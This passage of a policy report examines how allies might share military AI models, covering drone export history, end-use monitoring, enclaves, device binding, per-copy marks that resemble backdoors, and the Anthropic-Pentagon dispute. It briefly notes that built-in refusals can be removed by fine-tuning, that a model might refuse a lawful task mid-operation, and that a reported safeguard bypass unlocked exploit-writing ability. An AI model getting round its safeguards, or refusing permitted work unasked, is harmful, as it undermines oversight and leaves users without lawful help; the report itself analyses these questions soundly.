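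Some of those governments obtained armed drones anyway. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) counted 18 countries that obtained them from 2011 to 2019. Only three countries had them before then. The full article, reprinted by Majalla, reports that 11 of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones only to France. China had not joined the regime, claimed that its export models fell just below the strictest category, and imposed fewer conditions on their use.

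*The Sky's the Limit* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, notes that the Chinese drones dominated the export market although American ones were technically superior. Many buyers evidently settled for Chinese drones because they couldn't get American ones.

Turkey is the closest precedent for NATO. According to RUSI, it asked for the Predator in 2008 and the United States offered it unarmed Reapers instead. A former State Department official told ProPublica that Washington was worried about human rights, because Turkey planned to use the drones against Kurdish insurgents. Turkey accelerated its own programme, and in 2015 the manufacturer Baykar showed that its TB2 drone could hit a target with a Turkish missile. Turkey then used the TB2 in the same Kurdish conflict. By 2022, at least 14 countries owned TB2s.

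By refusing to share, the United States had also lost most of its say over where the drones went. When Ethiopia used Turkish drones in its civil war, American officials raised their concerns with Turkey but took no further action, ProPublica reports. One strike by a Turkish-made drone killed 59 people at a camp for displaced civilians.

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. CNAS blames American adherence to the Missile Technology Control Regime for the competition.

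That explanation is too simple. According to RealClearWorld's *Turkey and the Narrative Around Drones* (2021), Turkey began developing its own drone almost immediately after buying the Gnat-750, an early American model, and long before Washington declined to sell it armed drones. CNAS itself also credits the TB2's success in battle and Turkey's short delivery times. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) studied the spread of drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats were not the only factor behind it.

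Not every customer would have bought American drones. Nine of the 11 countries that bought from China were not democracies at the time, and the United States might have turned some of them away even without the regime. The record is good evidence that the United States could not stop armed drones from spreading by refusing to sell them once other suppliers existed, but weaker evidence that American sales would have kept countries from buying Chinese and Turkish drones.

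The United States eventually loosened its policy. In 2020 it moved some drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour out of the strictest category. In September 2025 it decided to review large drone sales the way it reviews fighter jet sales rather than missile sales, which would allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, according to Reuters. By then the competitors were well established. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook chapter, *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, reports that states are producing and exporting armed drones at much higher rates than before and that no binding treaty deals specifically with them.

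### How far does the drone precedent carry over?

The comparison with drones applies best to general language models, because an ally has even more alternatives than a drone buyer had. If an American company refused Poland a closed model, the Polish army could download an open one from France's Mistral or China's Moonshot the same day, without a contract. It would have to check a Chinese model for hidden behaviour, and might reject it because of that risk alone. The substitute would be four to seven months behind the closed model, but still good enough for much office work.

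China would gain less influence from that download than from selling a drone. A drone needs spare parts and ammunition, and Horowitz and colleagues point out that the United States can cut these off if a buyer breaks its rules. Downloaded weights keep working without the maker's support. For the same reason, an American owner that hands over weights has less influence over its ally afterward than one that sells it a Reaper. The argument for selling to keep influence is therefore stronger for hosted access than for weights, though an ally that fears being cut off may refuse hosted access for that reason.

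Another difference is that a model can be copied. A mistaken export of drones puts a known number of aircraft in the wrong hands, whereas a single mistaken export of a model may let the recipient pass the capability to anyone it chooses.

The precedent of armed drones is least useful for models trained on secret data. China could sell armed drones because it could make them, but no other supplier is likely to offer Australia a sonar classifier trained on the same recordings as the American one. If the United States refused to share its classifier, Australia would probably train a model on its own recordings and accept worse results in waters they didn't cover. It might still buy a complete sonar system from another country and use the model that came with it. Refusal would then weaken cooperation, but it wouldn't spread the American model or anything like it.

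The United States is loosening its rules on drone exports, but it still considers the risk that an exported drone will be captured. Under the 2025 policy, Saudi Arabia may receive more than 100 Reapers. However, the United States has not sold or donated large drones to Ukraine, which is fighting Russia, for fear that their technology could fall into enemy hands, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. A model's owner could also set limits based on the risk of capture, letting an ally run the submarine classifier on crewed aircraft but not on drones near an enemy coast.

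### Which models does the argument cover?

The argument that sharing speeds up proliferation fails for open-weight models that nobody has trained further on secret data, because anyone can already download them. It is also weak for closed general models that staff use to write and summarise. An adversary could use one, but it would have a substitute within months, and so would an ally that was refused the model.

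Sharing closed models with strong cyber abilities is harder to judge. These models are cheap to use, and a lead of even a few months may be valuable. AISI describes those months as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others can get similar abilities without safeguards. If only American defenders have access, British and Estonian defenders lose that time. This is a reason to give allied defenders hosted access early and to keep the weights in few places until the lead is gone.

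A model that recognises tanks in ordinary drone pictures is closer to the general models, because pictures of tanks are easy to find and any army that already flies drones can train a similar model. The comparison no longer holds if the model was trained on data from a secret radar, or if an enemy could learn from its weights which camouflage works.

The first three premises are hard to dispute for the submarine classifier and other classifiers that depend on secret sensors. A capable adversary could use the weights to hide from the allies, and could not download the same knowledge elsewhere. Whether the harm exceeds the benefit depends on the partner. Australia supplies recordings from waters that American aircraft visit less often, so refusing Australia might leave the United States with a worse model as well as a weaker ally. Norway flies the same aircraft near Russia's northern bases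 and could make a similar case. Sharing the weights with a NATO member that has no patrol aircraft or recordings to offer would create another place to steal them from, and that member could get everything it needs from the alerts.

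## Inspections and technical safeguards on exported models

An American owner that shares the submarine classifier with Australia will want to know where the copies go. For exported weapons, the United States relies on end-use monitoring, in which officials visit the recipient, count the weapons and check how they are stored and used. This suits missiles, because each one has a serial number and can be in only one place. The owner of a model has to depend much more on technical safeguards, and there is little public evidence of how well these work in military exports.

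### How American inspectors check exported weapons

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers equipment that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs the programme, and its rules, set out in *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring (EUM)*, require every recipient to let American representatives observe how it uses the equipment. Officials at American embassies do most of the checking.

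Routine monitoring applies to nearly everything. An official must check at least once each quarter, usually during a visit for some other purpose. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an official who noticed unfamiliar markings on American vehicles. The markings suggested that the recipient had moved the vehicles to a unit the United States had not approved.

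Enhanced monitoring is for more sensitive items. American specialists usually have to certify the storage site before delivery. Inspectors then return every year to check its security and count the items by serial number. An inspector might account for all 100 missiles in a sale by finding 94 in storage and records showing that five were fired in training and one is away for repair. The missile containers also have seals, and one official told GAO that he looks for tampering whenever he finds a broken seal.

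DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) requires officials who propose an item for enhanced monitoring to consider whether its loss would deprive the United States of a critical technical advantage, expose encryption that protects US communications, or give saboteurs or terrorists an easily hidden weapon. There would be a good case for listing a submarine classifier under the first criterion. The Pentagon does not publish the list of items under enhanced monitoring, so outsiders can't check whether it includes any AI models.

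Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for commercial exports, checks foreign buyers and shippers before the department grants a licence, before shipment or after delivery. It covers technical data as well as equipment, according to the National Law Review. In the 2025 fiscal year, the department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department judged 27 per cent of the closed cases unfavourable. The unfavourable rate for Europe was 22 per cent, down from 41 per cent the year before.

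An unfavourable result does not necessarily mean that an export was diverted. The most common cause was refusal to cooperate, which accounted for 55 cases. In another 20, officials could not confirm the order or its receipt. The department also uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks. The 27 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often military exports in general go wrong.

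### What auditors found

The State Department is supposed to investigate possible violations by foreign governments and relies mainly on the Pentagon to find them. By February 2025, a Pentagon tracker listed 158 incidents. For 76 of them, GAO found no information about the status or findings of the State Department's investigation. Only 32 of the 105 closed cases had a clear finding. The department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. It could not show that it had made a decision about reporting for more than 150 other incidents.

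One entry in the tracker concerned an American anti-tank missile that an adversary had obtained. The entry included the missile's serial number and listed the case as closed, but the responsible official told GAO he had not investigated it. GAO also looked closely at 12 incidents in 12 countries. American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations.

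Exported equipment is also hard to count during a war. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that serial-number inventories in Ukraine were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in closely monitored equipment, or 59 per cent, as of June 2023. The Intercept (2025) reported that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its monitoring. But GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had changed its wartime monitoring methods without assessing whether they guarded well enough against loss and misuse.

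The DoD Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in its *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025). Noury (2025) reported for Defense News that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the closely monitored items in Israel, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza.

British and Australian bases are much easier to visit than a depot near the front in Ukraine, so these figures probably overstate how hard peacetime checks would be within AUKUS. But the owner of a military model needs the checks most during a war, when allies are in a hurry and equipment moves quickly.

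Equipment that one ally passes to another is even harder to track. GAO found that neither the State Department nor the Pentagon verified the delivery of American equipment that other countries sent to Ukraine with permission. Officials who don't verify deliveries of physical equipment are unlikely to notice when one ally sends another a model file.

### A file has no serial number

An inspector who finds the submarine classifier on the right computer, in a locked room, still doesn't know whether other copies exist.

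A serial number embedded in the file would not help an inspector tell copies apart, because every copy would contain the same number. The inspector also would not find the shipping papers or customs records that a missile transfer might leave.

DSCA's rules require American consent before a recipient passes on technical data, so the legal duty covers files. But the categories that DSCA names for routine checks are all hardware, such as tanks, aircraft, warships and bombs. Blue Lantern can establish that a British firm exists and has a secure building, which is useful to know before sending it a model, but not how many copies the firm makes afterwards.

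It is hard to check how a recipient uses even physical equipment. GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry's activities were not designed to detect whether a recipient used equipment for an unauthorised purpose. An inspector might notice unusual markings on a drone or a bomb rack where there should be none, but the Australian sonar computer would look the same whether the navy was using it to track submarines or fishing boats.

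SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann considers forensic audits necessary for enforcing controls on software. He mentions them only briefly, but they would probably follow the same steps as other investigations of computer crime. An auditor would copy the disks and logs from the recipient's computers, then check who had opened the model, whether anyone had connected memory sticks and whether large files had left the network.

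The auditor could also search for copies by their hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so the auditor could easily find an exact copy under a false name. But changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the search would miss a fine-tuned version.

To find a fine-tuned version, the auditor could compare a suspect model's weights with those of the American original, because ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves many weights close to their starting values. If 9.9 million of the suspect model's ten million weights lay within 1 per cent of the original's, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence. A firm could disguise the match by rearranging the model's internal parts without changing its scores, so the auditor would first have to line up the parts of the two models. The comparison would not work on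 a model with a different design that the firm had trained by distillation.

An audit can find unauthorised copies of a model but cannot rule them out, because a copy may be on a memory stick that the auditors never see. Licensing authorities may also lack the skills to carry out audits. SIPRI raises this problem with spyware, which exporters can also send electronically.

Brockmann writes about national authorities enforcing their own export laws. British officials could audit a firm in Plymouth on that basis, but Australia would object much more strongly to American auditors copying its navy's disks. The rules for American encryption equipment offer a possible compromise. This equipment is subject to enhanced monitoring, but DSCA lets NATO, its members, Australia and New Zealand carry out the checks under their own policies. Australia could similarly audit its own networks and report the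 results, although the United States would then have to trust Australia and its audit.

### Keeping the weights on a host

The simplest way to prevent an ally from copying a model's weights is to keep them on the host's servers and let the ally use the model remotely. The host can also log the account, time, recording and score for each request, and warn an investigator when a user's behaviour changes.

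Keeping the weights on the host makes copying harder, while the log only reveals misuse, sometimes long after it began. Logging helped Anthropic and OpenAI connect thousands of accounts in the commercial distillation campaigns against them, but by then the accounts had already collected many answers.

Hosting is a mature technology, and NATO already runs Maven Smart System on its own servers, according to the programme's director. Because NATO is both customer and host, this arrangement protects the models from copying by member states but not by NATO itself. A supplier that also wanted to keep the weights from NATO would have to run the servers or keep its own staff in control of them. DSCA's rules similarly allow the United States to require that especially sensitive equipment remain in American custody abroad, at the partner's expense.

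Logs won't expose an insider whose requests all look normal, and detailed logs must themselves be kept secret. A record of every sound that Australian crews submitted would show which contacts worried them and where they were listening. The host could keep only the number and times of requests, but would then be less likely to notice that one analyst always asked about the same submarine.

### Encrypted weights in protected hardware

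An owner can also send its ally the weights in encrypted form and let only a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, decrypt them. The rest of the computer can send the enclave a recording and receive a score, but can't read the enclave's memory.

Before releasing the decryption key, the owner uses a procedure called attestation to confirm that it is dealing with a real enclave. The processor hashes the software inside the enclave and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The owner sends the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the software it approved.

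*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) proposes a way to protect models on small processors outside data centres. An ordinary program places the encrypted model in shared memory. Software in the protected area then checks the model's digital signature, because encryption hides the weights but doesn't necessarily reveal whether someone has changed them. If the signature is valid, the software decrypts the model and runs it. In this design, the ordinary program can't read or alter the model.

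Commercial versions already exist for larger machines. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor with this kind of protection, and notes that enclave-based encryption was among 167 security measures RAND recommended in 2024. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Dong and Wang ran a DeepSeek model in a protected environment on Intel processors. The paper also describes TBNet, a design that puts only one branch of a model inside the enclave. This could help when the protected memory is too small for the whole model, though the sonar classifier might fit in full.

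These examples show that the method can work in practice, but not that it would stop an intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* warns that existing enclaves were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It calls for a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the calculations and accept very few commands. Such a device would leave an attacker less software to exploit, but it is only a proposal.

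An enclave also does not protect weights that have left it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes a second layer of defence, a model that does not work properly without authorisation. A thief who got the file out of the enclave would then have a model that gave bad answers. But an attacker who could read the memory while an authorised model was running might be able to copy whatever made it work.

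### Binding a model to a machine or a date

Enclaves also let an owner decide which machines may run a model. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for devices outside data centres that would suit a drone. The manufacturer gives each device a public key, which anyone may know, and fuses the matching private key into its chip. The developer encrypts the weights with a model key, then encrypts that key with the device's public key. Only that device can recover the model key and run the model.

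For a fleet of 300 drones, the owner would encrypt the 40-megabyte classifier once and the model key once for each drone. With the shorter of the two key lengths in *Tessera*, each encrypted model key takes up 256 bytes, and the keys for the whole fleet take up about 77 kilobytes. The chip decrypts the weights as they move from the main memory to the AI processor, so a program that reads the main memory gets only encrypted weights.

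Britain could still send Norway the encrypted file, but Norway's devices could not run it unless the owner supplied a model key for each of them. This gives the owner a technical veto over onward transfer of the file, but not of the drone, because a drone that Britain gives away still contains its private key. Inspectors could check 300 devices by serial number, as Golden Sentry was set up to do, instead of looking for copies of a file. The owner could also stop the ally's own use by refusing a key for a replacement device.

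*Tessera* is a reference architecture, a design for others to build on, and does not document use by armed forces. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that would also prevent anyone from moving weights between devices, an idea it describes as new to its authors' knowledge. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges that complete controls built into chips are not yet available for most hardware.

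*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes two more physical ways to bind a model to a chip. One makes the model's correct operation depend on tiny manufacturing differences unique to each chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the chip, as the company Taalas does with language models. A chip with built-in weights cannot be sent electronically to another country, but Australian crews could not fine-tune the model either. Every update would require new hardware, so the retraining in flight at Upavon would have been impossible.

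An expiry date would limit how long a copy works. The enclave could stop running the model after 30 days unless the owner renewed its permission. The clock is the weak point, because a drone that has been under water for weeks has no independent way to check the date, and someone who captures the drone may be able to stop or reset its clock.

The owner could instead limit the number of recordings the model will score. A drone that scores audio from one microphone in ten-second segments makes 8,640 scores a day, or 259,200 in 30 days, so the owner might allow 300,000 to leave a margin. An enemy that captured the drone after ten days would have 213,600 scores left, plenty for testing its own submarines or training an imitation of the model. A lower limit would leave the enemy with fewer, but it could also disable the drone in the middle of a long patrol.

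### Cases that destroy the key

Anti-tamper design is meant to protect equipment from an attacker who can take it apart. Thin wires or pressure sensors in the case can detect when someone cuts or opens it, and the device then erases its decryption key. Without the key, the encrypted weights are useless. Erasing the key is faster than erasing the model, because a typical key is only 32 bytes long.

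American military exports already use anti-tamper features, as the AUKUS exemption's rule on them shows. How well they work is secret, because published test results would help an attacker. GAO's report describes an incident in November 2023 in which a foreign partner may have tampered with an American weapon. In February 2025, the State Department had still not finished its investigation, and the government was considering whether to supply more weapons of a similar kind.

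A tamper sensor needs power to react, and an attacker can study one captured device to learn how to open the next. False alarms also harm the ally. If 1 per cent of 300 drones erased their keys by accident each year, about three would lose the model, perhaps while following a submarine. Making the sensor less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also let an attacker do more to the device before the keys were erased.

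### A weaker version for export

Any of these safeguards may fail, so an owner may prefer to export a model that contains fewer secrets. It could leave its most secret recordings out of the training data, since a thief can't recover a recording that never influenced the weights. It could also train the export version to recognise only the submarines that matter to the ally receiving it.

Secret data is easier to remove from conventional military equipment than from a trained model. A country that wants to pass on American equipment for signals intelligence or electronic warfare must state on DSCA's standard questionnaire whether it will remove the contents of the database first. A database of enemy radar signals is separate from the receiver, so technicians can delete it and the receiver will still work. To remove secret recordings from a trained model, the owner would have to train a second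 version without them.

Exporting a weaker version of the model needs no new technology, but it gives the ally less than it wanted. If the full model detects 90 of every 100 passing submarines and the export version detects 80, the ally misses twice as many. British and American crews also lose the common picture that was one of the main reasons for sharing. If the ally has hosted access to the full model, it could train the export version on the full model's outputs and close part of the gap.

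### Marks that identify a leak

If an owner later finds a suspicious model, fingerprinting can help show whether it came from the owner's model. The owner records how its own model responds to a set of unusual sounds, then tests the suspicious model on the same sounds. If the scores match closely, the suspicious model probably came from the owner's. Fingerprinting doesn't show which ally had the copy, though, because ordinary copies all respond alike.

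To trace the leak, the owner can add a different mark to each ally's copy. It could train the British copy to give a high score to 20 artificial sounds that no submarine makes, and use 20 other sounds for the Australian copy. If an unrelated classifier has an independent one in ten chance of giving each sound a high score, the probability that it gives all 20 a high score is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. That is so low that the owner could be confident of a match even if later fine-tuning had erased part of the mark.

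A mark of this type resembles a backdoor, because both are hidden responses to a particular sound. An Australian engineer who found such a response could not easily tell whether the Americans had added it to trace leaks or an enemy had added it to hide submarines. The owner could disclose that a mark exists, but a dishonest recipient would then know to look for it. Two recipients could also compare their copies and look for differences.

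Marks do not stop anyone from using a stolen model, and they are useful only if the owner can examine the suspected copy. The owner is unlikely to get access to an enemy navy's sonar, so marks are better suited to models that turn up on the open market or in another ally's equipment. Even a clear match with the British copy would not show whether Britain gave the model away, an employee sold it or a hacker stole it. No public account appears to describe an exported military model that carries a mark.

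### A headquarters and a drone

SHAPE, a NATO headquarters, is a good place for hosted access because it has guards, a steady power supply, a secure network, and staff who can investigate a warning and close a stolen account the same afternoon.

The owner can add other safeguards on the host. An enclave would make it harder for an administrator to copy the weights, and a signature check would stop the system from loading a model that someone had altered in transit. Someone still has to review the logs. If 10,000 users each made 20 requests a day, the log would grow by 200,000 entries daily, so software would have to choose which ones a person should examine. A second host at another site would keep the model available if the first failed, but would create another copy to protect.

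An undersea drone can't use a distant host in the same way, because underwater links are too slow to carry its recordings. The drone could surface and use a satellite, but surfacing would interrupt its search and might reveal its position. If the enemy jammed the signal, the drone would have no classifier.

The weights therefore have to travel with the drone. An enclave and a case that erases the key can make the weights harder to extract. Binding the model to the drone does not help once an enemy has captured it. In the earlier invented example, a fleet of 300 drones had a 26 per cent chance each year that an enemy would capture at least one and read its memory. If the safeguards defeated nine out of ten attempts, the yearly chance would fall to 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent. The chance of at least one such loss over ten years would still be about 26 per cent.

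Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the attempts were independent. An enemy that learns to open one drone can probably open the next of the same design. The drones also all contain the same weights under different locks, so opening one exposes the whole fleet's classifier. This makes the weaker export version more attractive for drones than for a headquarters. The allies could keep the full model on a guarded host and put the weaker one, which they could accept losing, on the drones.

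A P-8A falls between these cases. It also has to work offline, but it spends most of its time at a guarded base, and its crew could erase the key before an emergency landing.

### Which safeguards work against which losses

Serial-number inspections, storage checks and anti-tamper features are documented parts of American military exports. Officials are also known to ask whether to remove sensitive data from some equipment before another country receives it. Companies use hosting and enclaves, and NATO hosts its own system, but public sources do not describe an ally running another state's secret model in an enclave. *Tessera*-style device binding, the secure weight module and models that work only with authorisation are research proposals.

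In the table, "harder" means the safeguard obstructs the loss, "reveals" means it may help someone discover the loss afterwards, and "less to lose" means the attacker or unauthorised recipient gets a less valuable model.

| Safeguard | Theft of weights | Capture | Imitation | Data recovery | Tampering | Unauthorised onward transfer | Status in military exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number inspections | No | Reveals a missing device | No | No | Reveals broken seals | Reveals missing equipment, not copied files | Documented for hardware |
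| Digital audits | Reveals | No | May reveal saved outputs | No | Reveals | Reveals | Proposed for models |
| Hosted access with logging | Harder | Harder, but unsuitable for an offline drone | Reveals | Harder | Harder, but one altered host affects everyone | Harder for weights, not for shared logins | NATO hosts its own system |
| Encrypted weights in an enclave | Harder | Harder | No | Harder | Harder, with signatures | Harder | Commercial products, no public case for a shared secret model |
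| Binding to a machine | Harder | No | No | No | No | Harder for files, not for devices | Proposed |
| Expiry date or limit on use | Limits how long a locked copy works | Limits use if the clock or counter holds | Limits the number of outputs | Limits the number of attempts | No | Limits how long the recipient can use it | No public case for a model |
| Anti-tamper case | No | Harder | No | Harder from a captured device | Harder | No | Documented for equipment |
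| Reduced export version | Less to lose | Less to lose | Less to lose | Less to lose | No | Less to lose | Data removal documented for some equipment |
| Marks in each copy | Reveals the source | May reveal that the enemy read the memory | Sometimes reveals | No | No | Reveals the source | No public case for a model |

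## What a supplier can forbid or withdraw

Most safeguards on exported models limit who can hold the weights. A supplier may also want to limit what an approved holder does with them. The Australian navy could be the right recipient for the submarine classifier and still connect it to a torpedo that fires without human approval. Alliances, treaties, governments and companies all have rules about such uses, but the rules vary greatly in how far they can be enforced.

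### Promises, a treaty and conditions of sale

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. These are political commitments, and NATO has no penalty for a member that ignores them. NATO could give the principles more force by writing them into its purchase contracts. A company would then be in breach if it delivered a model whose outputs nobody could trace, but the contract still wouldn't bind a member state that used the model.

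The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including all three AUKUS partners, but it isn't legally binding. Under the declaration, governments should keep military AI within international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's principle of governability also includes an off switch. In both cases the state operating the system controls the switch, and an exporter gets no right to disable a system because of objections to how an ally uses it.

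The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its parties to refuse an arms transfer if they know that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, the exporting state must weigh the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law and refuse if that risk is overriding. If it learns something new after approving an export, the treaty only encourages it to reassess. Britain and Australia are parties. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would not join. The treaty covers eight categories of weapon, such as warships and missiles, and their ammunition and parts. It would apply to a targeting model inside a missile, but perhaps not to the same model sent as a file, because it doesn't mention software.

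American conditions of sale go further, because the buyer needs permission to change how it uses the item. If Washington finds out about a breach, it can punish the buyer by stopping further sales.

A company's terms of service are only a private contract, but a company that hosts the model can enforce them immediately by closing an account. A company can also train the model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are built into the weights. An ally that holds the weights may be able to remove them by fine-tuning.

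### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over two such limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had begun using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, according to the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That September the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those two.

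In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk" to his department. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

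Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also found that the company had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Lin said this would have treated the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

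On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority concluded Claude's training could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges, who did not question the company's motives, as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

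In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objects to the operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. An allied defence ministry could raise the same objection to an American model. If Britain ran one on its own servers, the maker couldn't close Britain's account, but the model might still refuse a task in the middle of an operation. The objection is a good argument against limits that the supplier can change or hide, but a weaker one against two limits that the customer knows about before it signs, because the customer can use another model for those tasks.

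The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagree about what the limits are. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is much broader than the two restrictions in the company's petition. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, and Anthropic may have been describing its last offer to the Pentagon.

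The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

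Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it could not make the Pentagon remain a customer. The Pentagon did not find it easy to leave either. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Estonia or Norway would have much less bargaining power than the Pentagon with an American AI company, and would probably have to accept its terms or buy elsewhere.

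The dispute could also affect allied companies directly. The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its contract work, so a British firm with a Pentagon contract might have to stop using Claude on that contract. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to stop until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### When supplier and ally permit different degrees of autonomy

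Allies have no common rule on autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British defence ministry said in 2022 that it would not accept weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Both phrases are open to interpretation, so two governments could reach different answers about the same undersea drone.

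Suppose the American version of the drone is allowed to attack a submarine by itself, while Britain requires an officer's approval. If the classifier sends its alert to separate weapons software, British engineers can add an approval step between the two. If the supplier has sealed both in one unit, Britain needs the supplier's help to add that step. Approval also takes time. If the drone has to surface and wait 20 minutes for an answer, a submarine moving at 10 knots will have travelled more than three nautical miles.

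The supplier may instead be stricter than the ally. An American company might sell Australia the classifier to alert a crew but forbid its use in autonomous weapons, for technical as well as moral reasons. With a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, a patrol with 16 buoys gets a false alert about every two hours. A crew can listen to the recording and dismiss the alert, but an autonomous weapon might fire at whatever caused it, such as a whale.

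It is less clear whether American export law would stop Australia. The navy would still be using the classifier to hunt submarines, so it could argue that the end use had not changed. A supplier that wants to limit what the model may do without human approval should therefore write those limits into the authorisation. Otherwise, the two governments may not discover that they disagree until the weapon is ready.

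The problem is harder in a joint operation. If a British drone sent an alert to an American one, which then attacked without human approval, Britain would have contributed to an attack that its own rules might not allow. Britain could attach a condition to its alerts, much as NATO members mark an image "not for targeting", or the commander could apply the strictest country's rule to the whole force. A single rule is simpler, but it lets one ally's policy restrict how the others fight.

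### The June 2026 order

A government can withdraw a model even when its maker wants to keep supplying it. The United States did this in June 2026 with two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, neither of which was an AUKUS or NATO system. Both used the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and a limited set of users.

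On Friday 12 June, days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud service also withdrew them in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's other models remained available.

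The letter gave no details of the danger. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, says an American company had told officials about a way around the safeguards, raising fears that users could reach the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method that amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders have not been able to examine the government's evidence.

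Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the department's power to require a licence where an item might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

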